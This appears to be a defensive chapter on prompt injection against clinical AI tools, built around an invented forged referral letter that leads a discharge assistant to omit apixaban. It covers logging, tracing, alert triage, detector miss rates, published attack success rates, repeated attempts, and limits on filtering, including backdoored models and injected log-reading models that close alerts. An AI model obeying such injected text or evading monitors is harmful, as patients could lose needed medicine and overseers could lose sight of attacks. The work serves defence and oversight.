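Physicians don't always follow bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that performed worse in complex cases. They gave 228 US critical care physicians six such cases, with one of three types of advice. Physicians who received a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions. Had they always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been only 31.8%.

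Review therefore corrected many errors, although more than 40% of the decisions were still not the best available. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice did worse, at 42.9%. A plain proposal may be easier to judge and reject than looser guidance. This may also partly explain why the sepsis physicians resisted bad advice better than those in Barrit and colleagues' experiment, who faced a model that could generate arguments for its advice over several turns. But the experiments differed in many other ways, including the source of the errors, since no one had manipulated the sepsis system into giving poor advice.

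Wu and colleagues studied how physicians work with AI that nobody has tampered with. Their benchmark, NOHARM, contains 100 cases based on real requests from physicians to specialists, along with variants of each. Experts rated which actions would help or harm the patient. In April 2026, 101 US generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six of these cases. They had only conventional resources for two cases, access to GPT-5.4 for another two, and any resource for the last two. The physicians scored higher when AI was available.

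The physicians and GPT-5.4 also tended to make different mistakes. Physicians often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's. This supports having a person and a model work on the same case, since each can catch errors the other misses.

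On these untampered cases, physicians would have done better by accepting more of the AI's suggestions, but doing so habitually would also make them more likely to accept an injected one. They need to be able to tell which suggestions the patient's record supports, so the evidence shown on the approval screen probably matters more than a general warning to be sceptical.

Omissions need particular attention in this review. More than 80% of the severe errors AI systems made on NOHARM were failures to recommend something the patient needed. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks the same as a complete one. A physician reading the woman's discharge summary has to remember that apixaban belongs there, and one covering the ward for a weekend may not know her well enough to notice that it is missing.

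A hospital can test its approval process in a training copy of the record system. Staff could mix ordinary proposals with ones the chart doesn't support, including some that leave out a drug, and count how many of the unsupported ones physicians approve. Running the test at both the start and the end of a busy shift would show how much the result depends on workload.

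## Logging and monitoring injection events

If a physician signs the discharge summary without noticing that apixaban is missing, the hospital may not learn of the error until weeks later. The event log is then the best way to find out why the drug was left out. It is a time-stamped record of the tool's inputs, decisions and actions, and of its guardrails' decisions. In Liam Kearns's medical report generator, for example, gaps in the logs made it harder to tell which control had stopped an attack.

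### What to record

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record that software creates each time a medical model runs. It has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model, the user, the target (usually a patient), the inputs, internal material such as retrieved documents, the outputs, later outcomes, and feedback from users. The software sends the first message when the model starts and adds the rest as it becomes available, so a record exists even if the model crashes. A shared identifier links the steps of an agent's task.

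MedLog covers medical AI in general, so a hospital that wants to investigate injections has to add the guardrail's decisions and should include the events it blocked. Kahani and colleagues keep two histories for this reason. The agent works from one that omits blocked events, while a reviewer gets a complete one that lists each event with its rule and decision.

For the invented discharge summary, a record might look like this:

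```
run          R-48213, 3 March, 10:42:07 to 10:42:51
user         physician 2207, ward 6
patient      patient 90351, current admission
versions     model 3.1, system prompt 14, detector 2.2, rules 31

read         D-1  ward notes, this hospital             score 0.01
             D-2  medication list, this hospital        not scored
             D-3  referral letter, version 1, paragraph 5
                  sender given as outside clinic
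                  arrived by referral inbox, 28 Feb, 16:10
                  fingerprint 7c1e...                   score 0.03

tool calls   search outside correspondence              allowed
             propose change: stop apixaban              held

rule fired   medication change needs approval
output       draft S-771, cites D-3, apixaban absent
response     did not open D-3
             approved change at 10:44:20
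             signed summary at 10:44:38
outcome      (added later)
```

The detector scored the forged paragraph at only 0.03 because it contains no instruction. Nothing in this record would have raised an injection alert. The record is useful because it lists the source of each passage, which lets an investigator work backwards from the missing drug.

The log should record the physician's response in the same detail. An entry that says only "approved" would not show that the physician never opened the letter. Responses are also hard to interpret, as Noori and colleagues found in a Vietnamese hospital that used MedLog with a model predicting the course of tetanus. Clinicians annotated 1,105 of 3,406 records. For one patient, they dismissed or were unsure about five alerts in the six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that every dismissed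 injection alert was a false alarm.

### Tracing the forged paragraph

Suppose a pharmacist notices the missing apixaban 12 days after the woman goes home. The hospital should first have a physician contact her about restarting it. An investigator then opens run R-48213, sees that the draft cited the referral letter, and finds the paragraph that recommended stopping the drug.

The log shows when and how the letter arrived, but not who wrote the paragraph. The investigator calls the outside clinic on a number the hospital already has, not the one on the letter, and asks for the clinic's own copy. If that copy lacks the paragraph, someone changed the letter after the clinic finished it, or forged the version that arrived. Access records for the referral inbox may help determine which happened.

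To find other patients, the investigator searches for the paragraph's fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the text:

```
letters  = documents containing a passage with fingerprint 7c1e...
runs     = all runs that read any of those letters
outputs  = all drafts and proposed changes from those runs
patients = everyone named in letters, runs or outputs
```

In this invented case, the search finds the paragraph in six patients' letters, which all arrived through the same inbox in one week. The assistant has read four of them. Two of its drafts left out a blood thinner, but another physician restored the drug in one before signing, so only the first woman went home without her medicine. The two unread letters still need attention because the assistant could retrieve them tomorrow.

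An exact search can miss altered copies, since changing one character changes the whole fingerprint. The investigator should also look for similar wording and for other documents from the same sender or inbox. The search should include the assistant's own summaries, because once the physician signs the woman's summary, the false recommendation is part of the hospital's record. The assistant may then read it there during a later run without opening the letter.

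The record shows that the assistant read the letter before it omitted apixaban, but not that the letter caused the omission. The team could repeat the task in a test system, 20 times with the paragraph and 20 times without it. If the assistant omitted apixaban in 17 of the runs with the paragraph and none of the runs without it, the paragraph would be the likely cause. This test requires the same model, system prompt and documents, so it may be impossible if the vendor has withdrawn that version of the model.

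### What OpenTelemetry covers

Instead of inventing its own log format, a hospital can use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the records software produces about its own operation. Its basic unit, the span, describes one timed operation, such as a model call or a search, and links to the operation that started it.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives standard names to the contents of these records, including the model the application requested, the model that answered, the number of tokens, the tools the agent called and any errors. By default, though, the software should leave out the system prompt, the messages and the model's answers. Tool inputs, tool results and the list of retrieved documents are also optional.

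These defaults protect privacy, but they would prevent the investigation described above. The log would show that a model ran and called a search tool, but not that it had read the referral letter. Turning on the list of retrieved documents would improve the log and add little data, because each entry needs only an identifier and a relevance score. Developers may also have to add logging manually for tools that their own code runs.

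OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. Its notice *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for them. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository still had no official release on 21 August. The conventions there have the status "Development". A hospital can adopt them now, but it should record which version it uses, because a search could miss older records if a field is renamed.

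Logs of guardrail decisions are less standardised than logs of model calls. A May 2026 proposal on GitHub would add common fields for the rule that fired, its severity and the action taken, but each product would still define its own rules. Microsoft already has a record type that links each guardrail evaluation to the model call or tool call it protects. NVIDIA's *span reference* describes an experimental engine for its guardrail toolkit that produces OpenTelemetry records while a request runs. A hospital with several products may have to convert their records to one format before searching them together.

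### The conflict with privacy

A log that lets an investigator reconstruct the discharge summary contains the woman's diagnoses, medicines and letters. It also gathers material from many charts in one place, often for technical staff with no role in her care. Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, warn of a similar danger in debugging, where a snapshot of a model's working memory could expose an entire telemedicine transcript.

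The table compares four ways to reduce the risk.

| Method | What an investigator can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Read the passage without names and record numbers | Clinical details may still identify someone, and the link to other patients is lost |
| Hashing | Find identical passages and connect runs about one patient | The investigator can't read the text, and small changes prevent a match |
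| Separate storage | Reconstruct the run after gaining access to the text | The hospital has another sensitive store to protect |
| Restricted access | Read everything, if authorised | A breach of the store exposes everything in it |

Redaction is most useful when a hospital shares examples with a vendor. Guardrail software can remove direct identifiers, such as record numbers, and indirect ones, such as postcodes, as Aroua and colleagues describe. But if redaction is the only protection, an investigator who finds injected text cannot tell which patients need to be contacted.

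Hashing turns text into the kind of fingerprint used in the search above. A plain hash protects a record number only weakly, because an eight-digit number has just 100 million possible values and an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The hospital can still connect the hashes to patients, so it should continue to treat them as patient data.

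With separate storage, the routine log holds identifiers and decisions, plus a reference to the text, which is stored elsewhere. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with sensitive data because each store can have its own access rules. However, its conventions did not yet define a common way to write the references. MedLog also allows references in place of raw content. The reference has to point to the exact version the model read. If the clinic later sends a corrected letter that overwrites the forged one, a link to "the referral letter" will lead to the wrong text.

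These methods work better together. A security analyst could do most daily work with document identifiers, keyed hashes, versions, scores and decisions. To read a passage, the analyst would open a case, and the system would record who opened the text and why. Staff who administer the tool should not be able to edit or delete its log, because one of them might be the attacker.

Noori and colleagues suggest keeping detailed material for a shorter time than summaries, and recording full detail for only a sample of runs once a tool is stable. Sampling saves storage but makes investigations harder. If a hospital kept details for a random 10% of runs, the chance of having them for at least one of the four runs in which the model read the forged paragraph would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The chance of having them for all four would be 0.01%. Keeping a compact record of every run, including the identifiers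 of everything the model read, avoids most of this loss. The hospital should also keep the text long enough for a delayed harm, such as a stroke, to be discovered, and stop automatic deletion when an investigation begins.

### When a language model reads the log

Security teams increasingly use language models to summarise alerts and search logs. An instructing injection that failed against the discharge assistant remains in the stored text and might succeed against one of these models. The model could then describe the alert as harmless or, if it has permission, close it.

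Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, recommend language-model judges for routine screening of clinical tools, with people reviewing the cases the judges flag. They also recommend periodic human checks of the judges, which would help here. A hospital can reduce the danger further by giving the log-reading model scores, rule names and document identifiers instead of the suspicious passage. If the model does need the passage, it should have no tools, and ordinary software should accept only a fixed set of answers from it. It is also sensible to let the model raise an alert's priority but never lower it.

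The same caution applies to developers who reuse logs as training data or prompt examples. They should separate out flagged passages first and remember that the log will also contain attacks nobody flagged.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a hospital's tools process 10,000 inputs a day and one contains an injection. The detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. It will produce about 100 false alerts a day and 0.95 real ones on average, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. In general:

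share of alerts that are real = (a × t) ÷ (a × t + h × f)

Here a is the number of injected inputs, h the number of harmless ones, t the detection rate and f the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.95 | 49% |

At five minutes per alert, reviewing the alerts in the first row would take more than eight hours of staff time a day, and reviewing those in the second would take less than an hour. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, because with a 1% false-positive rate, still only 1% of alerts would be real.

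The 95% detection rate is also optimistic for unfamiliar attacks. Akinrele and Gowda's RoBERTa classifier caught only 10% of them at the same false-positive rate, which would make about one alert in 1,000 real. If the day's injection were the persuading paragraph about apixaban, the detector would probably miss it, and all 100 alerts would be false.

### Grouping alerts and linking them to actions

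Many false alerts have the same cause. For example, a clinic's standard letter may contain the line "disregard the previous medication list", and the assistant may read each copy several times. If 100 false alerts came from 25 distinct passages, grouping them by fingerprint would leave reviewers with 25 decisions instead of 100. Grouping can also expose an attack. An odd recommendation that looks like a clinical judgement in one chart deserves a closer look if the same sentence appears in six unrelated charts.

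Kellogg and colleagues make a similar case for pooling weak signals across tools. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses language models for discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in all three, but the pattern becomes significant only when someone combines the reports. An attacker's letter could also reach all three tools, so separate alert queues would split the evidence.

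Once a reviewer has cleared a passage, software can stop alerting on it. At the University Hospital of Bern, Noori and colleagues used MedLog to study a model that warns of organ failure in intensive care. They found that 16.5% of its alarms came in the first hour after admission, when a physician was usually already attending to the patient. The team stopped sending those alarms to physicians. Exemptions for injection alerts need to be narrower, because an attacker can exploit a broad one. A reviewer can reasonably clear the exact sentence in the clinic's standard letter, but clearing everything from that clinic would let the forged paragraph through unexamined.

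Alerts become more informative when software links them to what the tool did next. Suppose 80% of the injections that the detector catches are followed by a proposed medication change that the patient's findings don't support, compared with 2% of false alerts. Of the 100 false alerts, two would have such a change, along with 0.76 real ones. About 28% of this smaller group would be real. In terms of odds:

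odds of an attack = 1/9,999 × 0.95/0.01 × 0.80/0.02 ≈ 0.38

The first factor is the odds before any evidence, the second comes from the detector and the third from the action. The 80% and 2% are invented, and the real gain would probably be smaller because the two signals aren't independent. A genuine letter that changes a patient's treatment is more likely than other letters to contain orders that trigger the detector, and also more likely to lead to a medication change.

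Reviewers should use links between alerts and actions only to decide which alerts to review first. They should still review the remaining alerts, about 98 a day, because a fifth of the detected attacks would be among them. An unsupported medication change should also reach a reviewer even when the detector flagged nothing, because the change may be the only visible sign of a persuading injection.

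### Checking whether the controls still work

If a log shows no injection events, there may have been no attacks, or the detector may have stopped working. To help distinguish the two, staff can add letters with known injections to the records of fictitious patients and check whether the guardrail responds. The test set should include injections that instruct the tool, injections that try to persuade it, and harmless letters with similar wording. Clear labels, visible to staff but hidden from the tool, would stop anyone from treating the fictitious patients and keep the test results out of the real statistics.

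Small test sets give imprecise estimates of a guardrail's detection rate. If the guardrail catches 19 of 20 planted injections, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 99.9%. Repeating the test every week narrows this range and shows changes over time, provided the team regularly adds new cases. A detector that a vendor has tuned to the same 20 letters may do well on them but poorly on others.

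The hospital should also track the share of flagged passages by sender, document type, and the versions of the model, prompt and detector. A sudden rise after a detector update probably has a technical cause, while a rise confined to one referral inbox is more suspicious. Kellogg and colleagues note that hospitals may not know when a vendor has changed a model, so the hospital should compare the name of the model that answered with the name of the one the application requested. This check would miss an update that keeps the same name, though the planted cases might reveal it.

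Slow changes are easy to overlook in weekly totals. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − expected − allowance)

Here xₜ is this week's count and Sₜ is the running total. If a clinic's letters usually produce 10 flags per 1,000 passages and the allowance is 2, weeks with 13, 14 and 15 flags give totals of 1, 3 and 6. With a warning threshold of 5, the third week triggers a review, though no single week looks unusual.

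Such warnings can also be due to chance. Noori and colleagues used a CUSUM in Bern to track the difference in the model's accuracy between men and women. It briefly reached 0.231, just above its threshold of 0.225, and then fell again. They concluded that small patient numbers in some periods were probably the cause. Flags from a clinic that sends ten letters a month would be at least as erratic.

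Reviewing a sample of unflagged inputs can reveal injections the detector missed, but random sampling finds rare attacks very slowly. In the example with 10,000 inputs a day, the detector misses one injection every 20 days. A team that reviewed 100 random unflagged inputs a day would find a missed injection about once every five and a half years on average. If the team reviewed 3,000 inputs and found no attacks, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 unflagged inputs contained one, which could still mean up to ten a day.

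Reviewers should therefore focus on cases where an attack is more likely or would do the most damage, such as runs that dropped a long-term medicine, letters from new senders and passages that appear in several charts. A small random sample is still useful for finding problems nobody thought to look for. For smaller organisations, Kellogg and colleagues suggest a lighter programme with core safeguards, simple sampling and manual review.

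### From triage to suspension

Staff triage an injection event first by how far the injected text got through the system. The hospital can agree on its responses in advance, so that nobody on a night shift has to decide whether they have the authority to switch off a tool.

| What triage finds | Immediate response | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The guardrail blocked the text | Keep the evidence and search for other copies | Security team |
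| The model read it, with no visible effect | Stop tools from retrieving the document | Security team and the tool's owner |
| The output changed, but nobody acted on it | Withdraw the output and disable the affected function | Also the treating clinicians and the vendor |
| Someone acted on the output | Contact the patient's clinician at once and suspend the function or tool | Also the patient, safety and privacy officers, and any authority the law requires |

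Clinicians should still be able to read a document that the tool is blocked from retrieving, because the text around the injection may be genuine. In the invented case, the hospital could block retrieval from the referral inbox and turn off proposed medication changes while the assistant continues to summarise the hospital's own notes. If the team can't tell where the injected paragraph came from, or finds that it arrived by several routes, suspending the whole assistant is safer. Wards then need a workable alternative. For discharge summaries, staff need the original documents and extra time to write.

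Before restoring the function, the team should rerun the planted cases with the paragraph added to them. It should also correct the six patients' records, because deleting the forged letter from the inbox leaves the signed summary in place, and another hospital may already have a copy.

### Why the log can't give the attack rate

It is tempting to count the alerts and report how often the hospital comes under attack. The number of flags depends on attacks and on false positives:

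flag rate = attack rate × t + (1 − attack rate) × f

A hospital that knew t and f exactly could solve for the attack rate:

attack rate = (flag rate − f) ÷ (t − f)

When attacks are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate, f, makes the estimated number of attacks unreliable. Suppose the detector flags 101 of 10,000 inputs in a day and catches 95% of attacks. The formula gives about one attack if f is 1%, about 12 if f is 0.9%, and a negative number if f is 1.1%. Chance also moves the daily number of false alerts up or down by about ten, far more than the single attack the hospital wants to count.

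Counting only the alerts that a reviewer has confirmed removes most of the false positives but still leaves out attacks the detector missed. If the detector catches 95% of attacks and staff confirm five in a month, the estimated total is 5 divided by 0.95, or about 5.3. This estimate holds only if the 95% rate applies to the attacks the hospital actually receives, and planted cases measure the rate only for the kinds of attack in the test set. If half of the real attacks were persuading injections that the detector never caught, the total would be more than ten.

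The confirmed count is a minimum, assuming the reviewers are right. It also excludes anything that staff paste into outside tools. If the count rises from five to 15 after a detector update, the hospital may be detecting a larger share of the same number of attacks.

### What US law requires

US hospitals and their contractors already have logging duties under the Security Rule of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The rule (45 CFR 164.312(b)) requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity in information systems" containing or using electronic patient data. A clinical language-model tool that reads patient records is covered. The rule doesn't list which fields to log, so it neither requires nor prohibits logging every passage the tool retrieves.

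Section 164.308 also requires the hospital to review such records regularly and respond to security incidents. The Security Rule's six-year retention period covers required documentation but doesn't clearly extend to every raw log entry. If an injection exposes patient data, the separate breach rules may require the hospital to notify patients without unreasonable delay and no later than 60 days after discovery. An injection that only removes apixaban from a summary may be a serious safety incident without being a privacy breach.

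The Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter, more detailed Security Rule in January 2025. The proposal itself is not binding, and the existing audit standard applies until a replacement takes effect. Hospitals should check for a final rule and its compliance date.

Duties to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depend on whether the tool is a medical device. Federal law doesn't treat software that supports clinicians as a device if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and it doesn't analyse medical images. This exclusion doesn't cover patient-facing software, though others may. A tool that only drafts administrative text is usually not a device, while one that reads scans for signs of cancer generally is.

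Under Part 803 of Title 21, a hospital must report to the FDA and the manufacturer, within ten working days, any death that a device may have caused or contributed to. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown. Manufacturers generally have 30 calendar days to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and five working days for some events that need urgent action. Under Part 806, they must also report many corrections and removals made to reduce a risk to health.

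Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also requires manufacturers seeking authorisation for a "cyber device" to submit a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities after the device reaches the market. Cyber devices are broadly those with software that can connect to the internet and may be vulnerable to attack. None of these provisions mentions prompt injection, but a stroke after a manipulated recommendation could be reportable whatever caused the error, and the event log may be the only evidence that the device contributed to it.

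### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act sets more specific duties for "high-risk" systems. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that builds its own assistant can be both provider and deployer.

| Article | Responsible party | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
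| 15 | Provider | Ensure suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against inputs designed to cause errors |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor use, arrange human oversight, keep logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if the system presents a risk |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance after the system reaches the market |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, or ten after a death |

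Most clinical tools don't yet have to meet these requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable, and the National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives two start dates for high-risk systems. Rules for uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products under Annex I, including medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

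Articles 72 and 73 are in a part of the Act that generally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but they cover only high-risk systems, so in practice their duties should follow the later dates. The discharge assistant would probably fall under the 2028 date if its medication proposals make it a medical device that needs outside assessment. A tool that only formats a physician's dictation might not be high-risk.

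Article 12 of the AI Act largely leaves open what a clinical log must contain. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a public place. Technical standards may add detail, but only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The medical-device rules could also change, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify them and amend the AI Act's list of regulated products.

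Despite the delay, data-protection law already governs the patient information in EU hospitals' logs. The Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days and within ten for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health. This will remain the main route for reporting injuries after 2028, because Article 73 limits its reporting duty for medical devices to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. If the missing apixaban led to a stroke and the assistant were a medical device, its manufacturer would have to report the incident under the device rules today.

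## Why runtime filtering leaves a residual risk

A filter is any part of a guardrail that inspects text and blocks, removes or flags some of it. Experiments with detectors show that current filters miss attacks. People often confuse this finding with two other claims: that no filter can catch every attack, and that filters are not worth having. The experiments don't prove the first claim, and even proving it would not show that a hospital is safer without a filter. Hospitals' existing drug checks also miss many unsafe orders, which is a reason to improve the checks rather than switch them off.

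In an NCSC article on prompt injection, David C writes that detecting injections, training models to put instructions first and marking text as data may never remove the problem completely. He still recommends marking outside text as data, because it makes a successful injection harder. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, he argued that these methods are "doomed to failure", but that claim does not appear in the NCSC article.

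### The NCSC's case for managing the risk

Residual risk is what remains after an organisation applies its controls. David C wants security teams to manage it through how they design, build and run a system. If the system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. A tool that drafts summaries for a physician to check can tolerate more missed injections than one that stops blood thinners on its own.

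He would put more effort into ordinary software that limits a tool's actions than into keeping malicious text away from the model. He likes the simplicity of a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After reading the referral letter, the discharge assistant could only send findings and advice, because that is all the outside clinic may do. Applied strictly, the rule would disable much of the assistant, because so many charts contain outside text.

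David C warns against filtering with lists of known bad phrases, since attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. He also tells buyers to beware of claims that a product "stops" prompt injection, and to look for vendors who understand how their product reduces it.

### Published results for leading models

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Models have nevertheless become much harder to inject. The table shows how often at least one of 15 injection attempts succeeded on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The GPT figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the Claude figures come from Anthropic, as reported by The Decoder.

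| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

An attack succeeds here if text in untrusted content makes an agent take a harmful action, such as stealing data or making an unauthorised payment. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, against 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests in the first four months of 2026. Anthropic may have used different safeguards or a different selection of attacks, so comparisons within one company are more reliable than comparisons between the two.

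OpenAI's figure probably makes GPT-6 Astra look more resistant than it is, because people wrote the attacks months before its release and could not revise them in response to it. Model developers also help to study this kind of test. A 2026 paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues on a large public competition in indirect injection has co-authors from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in the UK and US. For a hospital, though, the main limitation is that the benchmark covers harmful actions and does not measure how often a false clinical statement, such as the forged paragraph about apixaban, would change a recommendation.

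On OpenAI's own automated test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, up from 96.23% of indirect attacks for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test, a simulated message board contained instructions to do things like disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in none.

Other models in the family may not be as resistant. GPT-6 Sol resisted only 97.13% of indirect attacks (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If both models took the same test, attacks succeeded about 14 times as often on Sol as on Astra. A hospital therefore needs the figure for the exact model its vendor uses.

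A report of an attack success rate should also give the number of attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that an average of 3.77% of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, far below the 27.0% in the table. The attacks were different, but much of the gap is probably because the lower rate counts single attempts and the higher rate counts groups of 15.

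VentureBeat compared four developers in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic had shown how attack success rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3.x. A hospital considering a Gemini 4 model should ask Google for injection test results that state the number of attempts.

Newer Claude and GPT models are also available. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's system card, has a section on prompt injection in agents. Anyone choosing a model now should start with these newer system cards.

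A model's vulnerability to prompt injection can depend as much on where it is used as on the model itself. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With Anthropic's additional safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

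The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

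If each attempt at an attack has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% after 10 attempts, about 63% after 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and 99.3% after 500. A defence that stops 99% of attempts can therefore still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

Real attack attempts usually aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The difference is probably because some scenarios were easy to attack, while almost every attack failed in others.

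Suppose a vendor tests ten tools, and attacks succeed 10% of the time on one and never on the other nine. The average success rate is 1%. If an attacker makes 100 attempts on a randomly chosen tool, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%, not the 63% it would be if every tool had the average rate. But at a hospital with the vulnerable tool, at least one attempt is almost certain to succeed, and the average doesn't show which hospitals have that tool.

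Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed. In tests, published defences have generally stopped far fewer adaptive attacks than their results on fixed attacks would suggest, and AI4I (2026) found a similar contrast for jailbreaks.

The risk implied by a published attack success rate depends on what the percentage counts. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. If this is the share of attempts that succeeded, there were about 0.8 successes per scenario on average. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the result is far better.

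The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the entry point. An attacker using a public chatbot can send hundreds of messages in an afternoon and read every answer. Forging referral letters is slower because the attacker has to get each letter into a chart and wait for the assistant to read it, usually without ever seeing the result. An estimate of fifteen attempts may therefore be too low for the chatbot and too high for the letters.

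### Layers that fail on the same cases

Kim and colleagues, whose survey covers 128 papers on agent security, argue that defences for single components are not enough and organise their review around defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection. The benefit of a second layer depends on what it does with the attacks that the first one misses:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

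Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they fail on exactly the same cases, the second layer adds nothing and they still miss 10%. Between these extremes, with ρ for the correlation between their misses:

P(both miss) = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

If the filters' misses have a correlation of 0.5, 55 out of 1,000 attacks (5.5%) would get through, compared with the ten that a hospital would expect from multiplying the vendors' miss rates.

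Two injection detectors could easily have strongly correlated errors. Suppose that 90% of attacks give the model an order and 10% try to persuade it, and that both detectors catch all the orders but none of the persuasion. Each detector misses 10% of attacks, and using both together still misses the same 10%. Sakib and colleagues' results somewhat resemble this example, since Prompt Guard 2 had no effect on injections that used persuasion and DataSentinel had very little.

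Two checks that work differently can miss far fewer errors together than either misses alone. In Ghafouri's study of faulty agent actions, fixed rules missed 29% of errors and a panel of language-model judges missed 13%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 3.8% of errors, and the actual figure was about 3%. A hospital can measure the combined miss rate for its own tool by running both checks on the same planted cases and counting the ones that both miss.

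Adding layers also increases false alarms. If either of two layers can block a letter, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless letters, together they flag nearly 2% when their mistakes are independent.

### Formal limits on filtering

Whether a filter can catch every attack while letting ordinary work through is partly a mathematical question. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved several limits on such filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. The paper covers all prompts that make a model produce harmful output, a broader category than prompt injection.

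The main theorem starts with any source of harmless prompts, as long as the prompts are sufficiently varied. It shows that there is some language model, and some source of attack prompts for it, for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the attacks from the harmless prompts. For any such filter:

P(filter flags an attack) ≈ P(filter flags a harmless prompt)

A filter with a 1% false-positive rate would then catch only about 1% of these attacks.

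The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of quickly sealing a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation that nobody can shortcut. The model runs long enough to open the message and act on it, but the faster filter does not. The theorem therefore depends on the widely used but unproved assumption that such puzzles exist.

Ball and colleagues also prove that if the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter with much more computing time fails. This resembles a model with a hidden backdoor, which Kim and colleagues rank among the most severe threats but consider less practical for an attacker. Separate theorems cover filters that rewrite prompts and filters on outputs, including output filters that run longer than the model.

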